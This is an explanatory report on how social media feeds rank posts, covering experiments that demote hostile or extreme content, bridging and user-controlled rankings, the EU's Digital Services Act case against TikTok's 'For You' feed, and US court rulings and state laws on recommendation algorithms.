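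In the summer of 2024, the team ran two parallel experiments, one that moved hostile posts far down the feed and one that inserted extra hostile posts taken from the feeds of participants on the same political side. Each experiment had its own control group and lasted ten days, with re-ranking on the last seven days. The table shows the differences from the control groups, with 95% confidence intervals for the main result. Warmth, anger and sadness are on 100-point scales.

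| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 727 | 529 |
| Hostile posts seen | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth towards the other party, while scrolling | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger while scrolling | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while scrolling | −3.68 | +4.38 |

A shift of two degrees is small, and both intervals for the main result come close to zero. The case for a real effect is that the two experiments moved warmth in opposite directions, as predicted. The researchers equate the changes with about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. They measured warmth the day after the experiment ended, so they cannot say how long the change lasted. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey.

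Oddly, increasing the number of hostile posts by 23% had about as large an effect as removing 91% of them. The extra posts were among the most hostile available, which may have made up for their small number. The intervals are also wide enough that the true effects could differ considerably.

The results help to explain why Meta's 2020 experiments found no change in political attitudes. Reducing posts from like-minded sources on Facebook barely changed how much uncivil content people saw, whereas Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all the hostile posts. A post's hostility may affect political attitudes more than which side it comes from.

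The re-ranking had no measurable effect on how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted. Hostile posts also got no more engagement than other political posts, so X might lose little by demoting them.

### Bridging

*Bridging-based ranking* is one way to choose which posts move up when a ranker moves hostile ones down. It favours posts that appeal to people on opposing sides. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* suggests that prioritising content popular with both the left and the right would highlight moderate voices and show where people agree.

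Suppose 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans would like post A, while 40% of each party would like post B. If the audience is evenly split between the parties, 45% would like A and 40% would like B, so a ranker that counts likes puts A first. A bridging ranker could instead score each post by its approval in the party that likes it less, which would put B first with 40% to A's 10%. X uses a similar principle in Community Notes, its system for attaching users' corrections to posts.

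"Bridging" can also refer to how a post is written. This kind of ranker scores posts for compassion, curiosity or careful reasoning, and doesn't need data on who approves of them.

Stray and colleagues tested both approaches in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. They invited other researchers to propose new rankings, and expert judges helped choose three. The team added two more, using text classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that partly funded those two.

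- *Uprank Bridging* sorted posts and comments by the average of six qualities: reasoning, personal stories, common ground, compassion, respect and curiosity. On average, items moved by about 30% of the length of the list, or 15 places in a list of 50.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* used the same six qualities but subtracted points for insults, threats, fearmongering, stereotyping, moral outrage and similar features.
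- *Diverse Approval* replaced posts about political and social issues with others that a language model expected both parties to like. The model marked each post out of five on behalf of an average Republican and an average Democrat, and a post needed at least three from both.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that contradict assumptions about the parties. An example would be a well-known conservative supporting a Democratic politician.
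- *Add News* inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets of varied political leanings, matched to the topics in the user's feed. These made up at most 15% of the user's daily posts.

One classifier meant to detect nuance mostly detected long comments, so the team dropped it. The team also never systematically checked the scores behind *Diverse Approval* against human judgments. If that ranking had little effect, the problem may be the scores rather than the idea behind the ranking.

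### Five rankings on three platforms

The extension changed the feeds of American volunteers on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. The analysis covers 9,386 people, including a control group that saw the platforms' usual rankings. In the table, polarization and good experiences are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes per day. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

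| Ranking | Polarization | Good experiences | Facebook | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 |
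| **All five combined** | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | −0.20* | +0.32* |

The polarization index combines people's warmth towards each party with how comfortable they would be having friends from it. Its overall fall of 0.03 standard deviations is tiny. The gap in warmth between the parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale, from an average of about 40, and that change on its own is significant only at the 10% level.

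Piccardi and colleagues' experiment found a 2.1-degree change in warmth towards the other party. Stray and colleagues call 1.5 degrees similar, but that figure is a change in the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties, and some of it seems to come from people cooling towards their own side. The effect on warmth towards opponents was therefore probably smaller than the comparison suggests.

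A more serious worry is that the fall in polarization was due to chance. The team had named ten main outcomes in advance. If the rankings did nothing and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level. But polarization fell under all five rankings, and the earlier experiment on X found an effect in the same direction, which both suggest a real effect. The rankings did not significantly change support for political violence, empathy with opponents, well-being or knowledge of the news. Even *Add News* did not improve scores on questions about recent headlines.

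*Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* account for most of the fall in good experiences. The survey asked, for example, whether people had learned something useful, felt a meaningful connection, or seen something bad for the world. Both rankings added posts from accounts that users did not follow. People often find it unpleasant to read news or have their assumptions contradicted. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* looks the most promising of the five because it reduced polarization without a significant loss of good experiences.

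People spent about 7% less time on Facebook, 11% less on Reddit and 11% more on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a healthier feed need not reduce the time people spend on a platform. The result on X supports this, because an outsider's changes could not have increased time there if X had already found the ranking that holds attention longest. But the extension recorded only time on computers, so some of the gain on X could be time that people would otherwise have spent on its phone app. The gain also depends on the ranking, since *Diverse Approval* reduced time on X by half a minute a day.

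### Who stayed in the experiment

The researchers restricted the study to people who did at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer, though most people mainly use their phones. The study didn't change participants' phone feeds, which probably weakened the effects. About 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and only 3,739 completed the last survey, in January 2025. People left the control group and the re-ranked groups at similar rates, so comparing them is probably fair, but the results come from volunteers who were unusually willing to stay in the study. Three of the rankings started only in October, so the survey answers for those groups reflect roughly three to four months of re-ranking rather than six.

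The effect may depend heavily on X. When the researchers excluded everyone who had used X before the experiment, the fall in polarization shrank to 0.015 standard deviations and was no longer significant. The estimate is less precise because the group is smaller, but Piccardi and colleagues also found their effect on X, so these findings don't establish that re-ranking works equally well on Facebook or Reddit.

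Such experiments are expensive. Stray and colleagues contacted over 250,000 people and spent more than $400,000 on recruitment. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, propose testing ideas on simulated users first. They gave feeds to 13,835 chatbot-driven agents and found that placing two news posts near the top raised the share of the agents' reactions that went to news from 1.1% to 40.8%. Real people are unlikely to respond so strongly, so the simulation is more useful for choosing between ideas than for predicting how large their effects would be.

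### Turning down the most extreme users

A team led by William Brady of Northwestern University tested feeds on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds for its users, so the team didn't need a browser extension. According to the university's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the team randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One was chronological, one imitated the engagement-based ranking of large platforms, and one reduced the reach of extreme users.

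The third feed addresses the overrepresentation of accounts that post often. If five of 100 accounts post 19 times a day and the other 95 post once, the five write half of all the posts. A chronological feed gives them half the space, and an engagement-based feed may give them more if their posts provoke people. A feed that gave every account equal space would give them 5%.

The engagement-based feed contained about 37% more political content and moral outrage than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it. Its users also came to see people in their network as more hostile to the other party. The feed that limited extreme users contained less toxic and outraged material than the engagement-based one, and its users enjoyed Bluesky more after the election. The chronological feed was also calmer, so some of the benefit may come simply from not ranking by engagement.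 Bluesky's users lean left, so the result may not apply to a more divided platform.

The university's two accounts disagree about how the new feed worked. The press release says it made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. But in Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), Brady says the team made no "top-down decision about content itself" and only evened out users' voices. The approach Brady describes is easier to defend, because it limits how much space anyone can take up rather than judging what they say.

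### Sliders for values

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let users decide what to promote. Their system has a slider for each of Schwartz's 19 basic human values, such as caring and wealth. Users set each slider from −1 (show less) to 1 (show more). A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The system then multiplies each rating by its slider setting and adds the results, a weighted sum like the one X's ranker uses.

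Suppose a user sets caring to 1, wealth to −0.5, and the rest to 0. A post about a charity auction, rated 5 for caring and 2 for wealth, scores 4. A post showing off a sports car, rated 0 for caring and 6 for wealth, scores −3 and ranks lower.

To test whether users could see the effect of their choices, the researchers showed 250 people pairs of unlabelled feeds and asked which one followed their settings. People who had moved one slider were right 72.6% of the time, and those who had moved more than one were right 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Assuming people guessed whenever they didn't recognise their feed, they recognised it about 45% of the time after moving one slider and 23% after moving more than one.

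Forty-seven people who could move every slider produced the 188 re-ranked feeds that hardly resembled X's order. Their settings mostly matched the values they had reported in a questionnaire, which suggests they were not moving sliders at random. Some complained of having too many options. The test lasted a single session, so it cannot show whether people would keep using the sliders or how such a feed would affect their attitudes.

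### Is well-meant re-ranking manipulation?

Every feed has to put some posts first, and X's formula already raises angry ones, so a formula that lowers them does not disturb a neutral order. Piccardi and colleagues similarly argue that platforms already control what people see and that the researchers' experiment introduced no extra risks.

This defence is convincing when applied to the participants who saw fewer hostile posts, but not to those who saw more. The added posts were already on X, but the experiment showed them to people who had not seen them, and made those people angrier and sadder. The better defence is that participants had agreed to take part and could leave at any time, and that the effects were small.

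Critics can accept that any ordering of a feed influences users and still object to choosing one for its effect on how users feel about other people. A librarian has to put some books at eye level, but choosing the ones most likely to make readers fonder of a political party is a different kind of decision, even if the books are good. On this view, anyone who steers people's attitudes needs their consent to that specifically.

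Participants consented, but their consent may not have been fully informed. In the recruitment question for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, researchers said they were studying the effects of social media and trying to make "a better user experience". They mentioned small changes to what people would see, but not an attempt to change their political feelings. They had a good scientific reason to leave this out, since people who know a study's aim may give the answers they think the researchers want. A company that adopted the same ranking permanently would not have this reason to withhold its aim.

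If manipulation means hidden influence, such a company would be in a weak position, because the influence would be deliberate and most people would not notice it, as 74% of Piccardi and colleagues' participants did not. But moving outrage down the feed arguably removes an appeal to people's weaknesses instead of exploiting them. Good intentions alone are a poor defence, because people disagree about what is good. Opposing cooperation with the other party is an ordinary political position, and moral outrage has driven campaigns against real injustices. Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it, but a classifier that penalises outrage does so whether or not the outrage is deserved.

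Demoting hostile posts may also affect the parties unequally. Piccardi and colleagues' classifier flagged 34% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds and 29% in Democrats', although the effect on warmth did not differ significantly between the parties. Their second experiment showed that the same software can make people colder towards their opponents, so a platform owner who wanted an angrier electorate could reverse the ranking.

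### Would user choice solve the problem?

If people choose a ranking and know its purpose, the influence is no longer hidden, and they have consented to it. The slider study suggests that such choices work best with few controls. One switch labelled "less political hostility" would probably give people more real control than 19 sliders whose combined effect they can barely recognise.

Many people would never use the switch, however. In the 2023 experiment on X, about three-quarters of participants were already using the default feed when they enrolled. Someone still has to choose the default, and that choice will affect more people than all the optional settings.

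Letting users choose what they see may also fail to reduce hostility. When Milli and colleagues built feeds from users' stated preferences, posts attacking the users' political opponents remained about as common. Some users may sincerely want such posts, but the resulting ill feeling also affects people who had no say. A platform may therefore have to trade off respecting each user's wishes against calming politics.

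A reasonable compromise would be to make a calmer ranking the default, tell users plainly what it does, and let them turn it off in one step. Telling them might weaken the effect, though, because people who know that a feed is designed to soften their view of opponents may distrust what it shows them. A platform could test this by giving the calmer ranking to two random groups, explaining its purpose to only one of them, and comparing both with a third group whose feed stays the same.

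## How the European Union applies the Digital Services Act to feeds

Platforms in the European Union can choose their own default ranking, but the largest are accountable to a regulator for its effects. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to them since 2023, does not forbid engagement-based ranking. But in November 2026, the European Commission accused TikTok of harming users by showing them more and more of whatever they watch, a charge that could apply to most popular feeds.

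### What the law requires of a feed

Article 27 requires all but the smallest online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions, in plain language, which criteria matter most in deciding what a user sees, and why. If one of these platforms offers several rankings, it must let users switch between them from the feed itself.

The other duties apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Under Article 38, these companies must offer a version of each recommender system that works without *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. A chronological feed is one way to comply. TikTok's alternative shows videos that are popular locally and around the world.

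Articles 34 and 35 impose the most demanding duties. A company must look for *systemic risks*, which are society-wide harms that its service could cause or worsen, including harm to elections, fundamental rights, and physical or mental well-being. It must do this at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks. It must consider how its recommender system contributes to them, and then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. Article 40 lets approved researchers obtain internal data to study the same risks, and gives researchers access to data already public on the platform.

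The Commission can fine a company that breaks these rules up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. To find a breach of Articles 34 and 35, it has to show that the company overlooked a foreseeable risk or did too little about it, which is easier than proving what a feed did to anybody's health or vote. Under this test, a platform owner who deliberately favoured one party would breach these articles only if the company failed to assess and reduce the effect on public debate.

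### How a feed becomes a rabbit hole

According to the European Commission's notice of 6 November 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more videos of that type TikTok recommends. The Commission calls the result a "rabbit hole" and considers it harmful when the videos concern subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image.

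A made-up example shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose 5% of the videos in a girl's feed are about weight loss. She watches each of those for 30 seconds and every other video for 10. Each time the system updates her feed, it gives weight loss the same share of her videos as it had of her viewing time.

| Updates so far | Share of videos about weight loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 14% |
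| 2 | 32% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 4 | 81% |

She watches weight-loss videos for three times as long as other videos throughout, so her tastes have not changed. The system has no information about whether she watches them because she enjoys them or because they worry her. If she now taps "not interested" and the system halves the number of weight-loss videos relative to the rest, their share falls to 68%. After one more update, it rises to 86%.

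Real feeds would narrow less neatly than this example because they mix in new subjects and use many other signals. But the example resembles the Commission's account of why TikTok's controls fail. In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, Martin (2026) reports that officials said refreshing the feed helps only briefly and "not interested" stops working after a while. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission's explanation that the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of users' "choice to see less of certain content".

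### The charges against TikTok

In the Commission's preliminary view, TikTok failed to assess this risk properly and to reduce it effectively. According to Martin, investigators spent two and a half years developing their methods and obtained internal documents and data. Psychologists, psychiatrists and system designers helped them study about 20,000 videos. The investigators chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, including trends such as "what I eat in a day". An official told journalists that the investigators had not needed the exact algorithm.

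TikTok's 2025 risk report under the DSA gives some support to the charge of poor assessment. Isola (2026) examined it in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* In the report, TikTok accepted that repeated viewing of "concentrated content" may harm well-being even when every video is allowed. But it rated this risk together with others, including extended use and dangerous challenges, in a broad category of "online engagement risks". It rated the category medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. The report contains little about what users see after an initial video, such as how often similar ones follow or whether they become more extreme.

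TikTok's main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models, which are supposed to break up runs of similar videos. TikTok does not state in its risk report how much repetition they allow. As evidence for the lower rating, TikTok cited its removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola objects that dispersion applies to videos that break no rules, so removals can't show whether it works. TikTok also measured its user controls by how many people used them rather than by what happened to their feeds afterwards.

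This is a fair criticism of the report, but it doesn't prove that the safeguards fail, because TikTok could have good measurements that it did not publish. The Commission says its own tests show that the safeguards fail. It is keeping its specific testing methods secret so that platforms cannot game them.

### What TikTok would have to change

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want and to stop using viewing time as a signal, according to Bot Mutiny. It also wants regular tests of the algorithm and controls that are easier to find. A Commission spokesman said TikTok would have to change its business model in Europe (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich*).

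Ignoring viewing time would break the loop in the example, provided the girl did not also like or comment on the weight-loss videos. It would also make the feed less useful to people who watch cookery videos but never press a button, because viewing time is the only signal every viewer gives on every video. It would not protect a teenager who sincerely asks for weight-loss videos. Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter showed that ranking by stated preferences produced a less angry feed, but they asked adults about individual posts, and TikTok would have to get such answers from people who rarely give them.

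A limit on repetition would be more direct. A platform could, for example, cap each sensitive subject at 10% of a user's feed and still use viewing time to help choose everything else. But someone would have to decide which subjects are sensitive, and a person recovering from an eating disorder might want more than 10% of their feed to come from others who have recovered.

TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). Its spokesperson said the Commission had misrepresented how the platform works and that users already have direct and intuitive control over what they see. TikTok can now inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing. The Commission will consult a board of national regulators before deciding whether to confirm the breach.

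The procedure has no fixed deadline, and the Commission says it wants a solution rather than a penalty. TikTok could offer binding commitments, as it did to end a case about advertising transparency in December 2025. If TikTok does not offer enough, the Commission could fine it, though Ströbele Romero notes that past fines have been far below the 6% limit.

Officials told journalists that the November case was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged the engagement-based recommender system of a major platform, and as far as they knew the first such enforcement action anywhere. Whether that is right depends on how one reads the Commission's provisional finding in February 2026 that TikTok's addictive design broke the DSA. That finding listed the personalised recommender system alongside infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications. It is mainly about what keeps people on the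 app, whereas the November case is about what the app shows them. The two are hard to separate, because a feed that finds the videos a user can't stop watching also keeps that user scrolling.

### The slower case against X

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA for deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and giving researchers too little data, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). The deceptive design was the blue tick, which once meant that Twitter had verified an account but which anyone could now buy. This final decision did not concern X's ranking.

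The same proceedings, opened in December 2023, also cover X's recommender systems. In January 2026 the Commission extended its investigation of these systems to all the systemic risks they pose, including those from the switch to a ranking system based on Grok. It also opened a separate investigation into Grok's other functions on X, after users made sexualised images of real people with it. The Commission is examining whether X sent it a risk assessment of those functions before launching them.

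The Commission does not seem to have made a preliminary finding on X's ranking by 6 November 2026, since officials described that day's action against TikTok as the first of its kind. The investigation into X had lasted nearly three years, a long time for a feed that changes every few months. If Musk was right that ranking had been "purely AI" since November 2025, the system that first prompted the inquiry had already been replaced when the Commission extended it.

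The DSA suits the dispute over X's politics better than the French criminal inquiry in one respect, because the Commission doesn't have to prove that anybody ordered the feed to be biased. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranked feed made some Americans' opinions more conservative. That result makes an effect on European politics foreseeable, though nobody has shown one, and X would have to show that it had investigated the possibility. In January 2025 the Commission ordered X to keep internal documents about future changes to its recommender system, so there should be a record of what the company considered.

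### Does the evidence support the rabbit-hole claim?

Fairly strong evidence shows that TikTok's feed can narrow around a distressing subject. TikTok acknowledges in its risk report that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see. In 2023 Amnesty International tested the feed with automated accounts that posed as 13-year-olds interested in mental health. After five or six hours, nearly half the videos they received were about mental health and potentially harmful.

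Such tests with automated accounts show what the system does to a user who keeps watching one subject. They cannot establish how common rabbit holes are, because real people get bored and stop watching, and the tests don't measure how many keep going. Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues recorded what American volunteers saw on YouTube and reported in 2023 that it seldom recommended extremist channels to people who did not already subscribe to such channels, although critics had long suspected that its recommendations led ordinary viewers to extremism. The study covered a different platform and a different kind of content, so it doesn't refute the Commission.

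The evidence that rabbit holes damage mental health is harder to judge. A Commission spokesman listed stress, anxiety, low self-esteem and worsening eating disorders among the possible effects. But unhappy people may look for sad videos, so the feed could be reflecting their state as well as worsening it. Separating the two would require an experiment.

TikTok may have already run an experiment on reducing repeated exposure to harmful subjects. According to Martin's summary of a Bloomberg report, the company withheld changes meant to prevent such exposure from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His death alone can't show whether the changes would have helped him. But if TikTok chose the group at random, comparing it with everyone else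 would show how far the changes reduced repetition. Matching the groups to surveys or health records could show whether the changes also reduced harm. American senators demanded answers about the control group in August 2026, and the Commission could ask TikTok for the same data.

### The feed without profiling

A user who wants to escape a rabbit hole can already switch to the feed without profiling that Article 38 guarantees. How much this helps depends on whether people use it, and the platforms' designs do little to encourage them. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled against Meta in a case brought by Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group. Facebook and Instagram let users choose a feed without profiling, but switched back to the profiled one when users reopened the apps. The court ordered Meta to make the choice last, and Meta said it would appeal.

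On X, only about a quarter of the participants in the 2023 experiment had chosen the chronological feed. The share of TikTok users who choose the non-personalized feed is probably lower, because most people go there for videos from strangers, and a list of locally popular videos is a poor substitute for a feed based on their interests.

A feed without profiling can also be worse in some ways. In 2020, Facebook's chronological feed contained more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources than its ranked feed. Article 38 lets users opt out of profiling, which is valuable in itself, but it does not guarantee them a calmer or more accurate feed.

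### Researchers' access to data

Researchers' access to platform data has worked badly so far. The Commission fined X partly for obstructing it, and in October 2025 provisionally found that TikTok, Facebook and Instagram were also failing to give researchers adequate access to public data. The rules for requesting internal data took effect only that month, more than two years after the DSA began to apply to the largest platforms.

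Without internal data, researchers studying X had to rely on volunteers' browser extensions and could only guess why a post had appeared. Internal data could show things that extensions cannot, for example how many users receive more than 50 videos on one distressing subject in a day. Outsiders could also use it to check the Commission's claims about TikTok, which currently rest on unpublished tests.

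### Is it censorship?

The DSA's most prominent critics are American. In July 2025 the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee published a staff report calling the DSA a "foreign censorship threat". Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the fine against X was an attack on American platforms and the American people.

Critics argue that because "systemic risk" is a vague term and the possible fines are enormous, a cautious company will suppress lawful opinions without being asked. If the company applied the same rules worldwide, Americans' posts would reach fewer people too. Critics also distrust the Commission as an enforcer because it is a political body that proposes laws as well as a regulator, and its own members are among the politicians X's users criticise.

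The fine against X is a poor example, since the Commission imposed it for a misleading badge and missing data and did not require X to remove or demote any opinion. The case against TikTok is a better one, because the Commission wants people to see fewer videos in a row even though the videos are legal and comply with TikTok's rules. Officials stress that they are not asking TikTok to remove anything.

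Whether that answers the critics depends on the remedy. If TikTok stops using viewing time as a signal, the change applies equally to videos about depression and videos about football, so it restricts no particular kind of speech. But breaking up runs of videos on chosen subjects requires TikTok to decide which lawful speech is harmful in quantity, and the Commission to judge that decision. The potential for abuse seems small when the subject is body image. Applying the same method to "harm to public debate" would be much more worrying, because a regulator could come to treat repeated criticism of immigration policy, or of the Commission, as a rabbit hole. The DSA also requires companies to consider freedom of expression when they choose their measures, but courts have had little opportunity to say how much weight companies must give it.

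### Proposed rules on addictive feeds

Two new proposals would replace some of this case-by-case judgement with specific rules. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, five days after its finding against TikTok. Services would have to let users disable features that are designed to encourage compulsive use or can reasonably be foreseen to do so (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Those named in Article 17 include autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and rewards for daily use. Another article would ban interfaces likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers". A similar ban in the DSA covers only online platforms, but the new one would apply to every business with an online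 interface (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Fines could again reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

As described so far, Article 17 would affect how a feed scrolls more than how it ranks videos. The girl in the example could turn off endless scrolling and still see mostly videos about weight loss.

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects more broadly in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, expecting the off switches to become as tiresome as cookie banners and worrying that companies will use them as a defence against charges of manipulation. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn the features themselves off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Among those who supported EU action on addictive design in the Commission's consultation,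 58% wanted consumers to have to opt in. Respondents to such consultations are not typical users, but the low use of optional feeds suggests that the default would matter far more than offering a switch.

The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, is stricter but protects only minors. Accounts differ on how it would affect ranking. LaCasse, in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, lists a ban on "profiling-based recommender feeds", while officials told journalists that it would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. The difference is large, because the second version would let a platform keep using viewing time as long as it also used signals other than engagement.

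The KIDS Act could also change many adults' feeds. Galissaire (2026) points out in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* that the act's design rules would apply to every user unless the platform had established that the person was over 18. An adult who declined to prove their age would get the feed designed for minors. Both proposals still need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments, and the Digital Fairness Act would apply only a year after it entered into force.

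## Laws on recommendation algorithms in the United States and China

Several American states already restrict the feeds that platforms may show to minors, much as the European Commission proposes to do. But in the United States, companies can challenge such laws under the constitutional right to free speech and under a federal law that protects websites from lawsuits over users' posts. China regulates feeds more strictly than the United States or the European Union, and requires companies to promote material the government approves of.

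### Is a ranking the platform's own speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, and it protects a newspaper's choice of what to print. Platforms argue that ranking posts is the same kind of choice.

The Supreme Court considered this argument in *Moody v. NetChoice*, which concerned Florida and Texas laws limiting how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts. Supporters of the laws believed platforms were silencing conservatives. On 1 July 2024 the court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). The majority also gave guidance that when a platform selects and orders posts by its own standards, as Facebook does in its main feed, the result is the platform's own expression. A state therefore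 cannot make the platform change the mix just to get a different balance of views.

In a footnote quoted by JD Supra, a legal publisher, the court's majority said it was not dealing with algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online" without regard to any content standards. McBrien (2024), in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, reads the ruling as signalling protection only for ranking that enforces a platform's content rules. On this reading, companies would have to prove that their other ranking choices express anything.

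Real feeds are hard to classify this way. X's software predicts users' reactions, but people at X chose how much weight each reaction gets. When Facebook set the weight of the angry reaction to zero, it was both adjusting an engagement formula and deciding that posts that make people angry deserved less space.

Under this distinction, the First Amendment would probably protect an owner's order to favour one party's posts, because that is an editorial choice. A company that ranks posts only to increase viewing time has a weaker claim to protection, even though it has no political aim.

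### Does Section 230 cover recommendations?

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a website is not legally the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user libels a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but not Facebook. Courts disagree about whether this protection applies when the platform's software picks a post and shows it to someone who did not ask for it.

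TikTok's "For You" feed showed ten-year-old Nylah Anderson a video of the "Blackout Challenge", which encourages people to choke themselves until they pass out. She copied it and died. Her mother sued, alleging that TikTok knew about the challenge and that its algorithm recommended the videos to children. A trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230. The federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania revived it in August 2024, in the Third Circuit's *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc* (2024), reasoning as follows:

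1. Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided.
2. Under *Moody*, a curated feed is the platform's own expression.
3. Recommending the video was therefore TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 does not cover.

The judges limited their ruling to recommendations. They said TikTok might have been more like a repository of other people's material if Nylah had found the video by searching. They also relied on TikTok's concession that its algorithm, as the complaint described it, was no different from those in *Moody*. A third judge, Paul Matey, wanted to revive part of the case on other grounds, arguing that Section 230 protects a company from liability for hosting a video, but not for recommending one that it knows could be harmful.

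Other courts have ruled the opposite way. In February 2025 another federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, rejected a claim by the child of a man whom the white supremacist Dylann Roof murdered in a Charleston church in 2015. The suit alleged that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalise Roof. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wins Section 230 Suit Brought by Hate Crime Victim’s Child* (2025) quotes Judge Barbara Keenan's reasoning that the claims attacked how the algorithm sorts and distributes other people's content. One judge dissented in part, arguing that the recommendations could be Facebook's own speech.

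Later that year, a divided New York appeals court went further in *Patterson v. Meta*, which arose from a racist mass shooting in Buffalo. The majority held that both Section 230 and the First Amendment protect recommendation algorithms, according to the law firm Cahill's summary, *N.Y. Appellate Court Holds That Section 230 and First Amendment Protect* (2025). The majority warned that ruling otherwise would "result in the end of the Internet as we know it".

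| Case | Is the ranking the platform's speech? | Does Section 230 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) | Yes | No |
| *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Charleston case | Not the basis of the ruling | Yes |
| *Patterson v. Meta* (2025) | Yes | Yes |
| *Meta v. Bonta* (2026), on California's feed law | No | Not decided |

Under *Anderson*, the more a platform insists that its ranking expresses its own views, the harder it becomes to argue that a harmful recommendation was somebody else's speech. Justice Clarence Thomas has complained that platforms accept full responsibility for their sites when this wins them constitutional rights, but disclaim it when they could be held liable.

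The trade-off is not logically necessary, though. A newspaper that prints a reader's letter uses its own judgement and also publishes someone else's words. Websites make the same kind of choice, and Section 230 can protect them from liability for the words even though the choice was theirs. Anderson's mother answered that the feed adds its own message by telling users that they will find the videos interesting. That is true, but this message conveys little, and the video was dangerous because of its content.

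A platform that loses Section 230 immunity can still win the case. Anderson's mother would have to prove that TikTok's design was defective or negligent and that it caused her daughter's death. Goldman (2024) notes in *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit* that the Blackout Challenge is older than TikTok, and argues that holding the wrong party liable does not bring justice.

### State laws on minors' feeds

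California's SB 976, passed in 2024, bars platforms from showing minors feeds based on their past behaviour unless a parent consents. New York's similar SAFE for Kids Act, passed the same year, also bans notifications about such feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. without a parent's consent. The New York law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises its rules. Her office published a draft in September 2025. Both laws still let minors search and see posts from accounts they follow, including in a chronological feed.

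The trade association NetChoice challenged the California law first. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, largely ruled against NetChoice. The judges said that whether a feed is expressive depends on how each company's algorithm works, so an association could not argue the point for all its members. Meta, Google and TikTok then sued separately.

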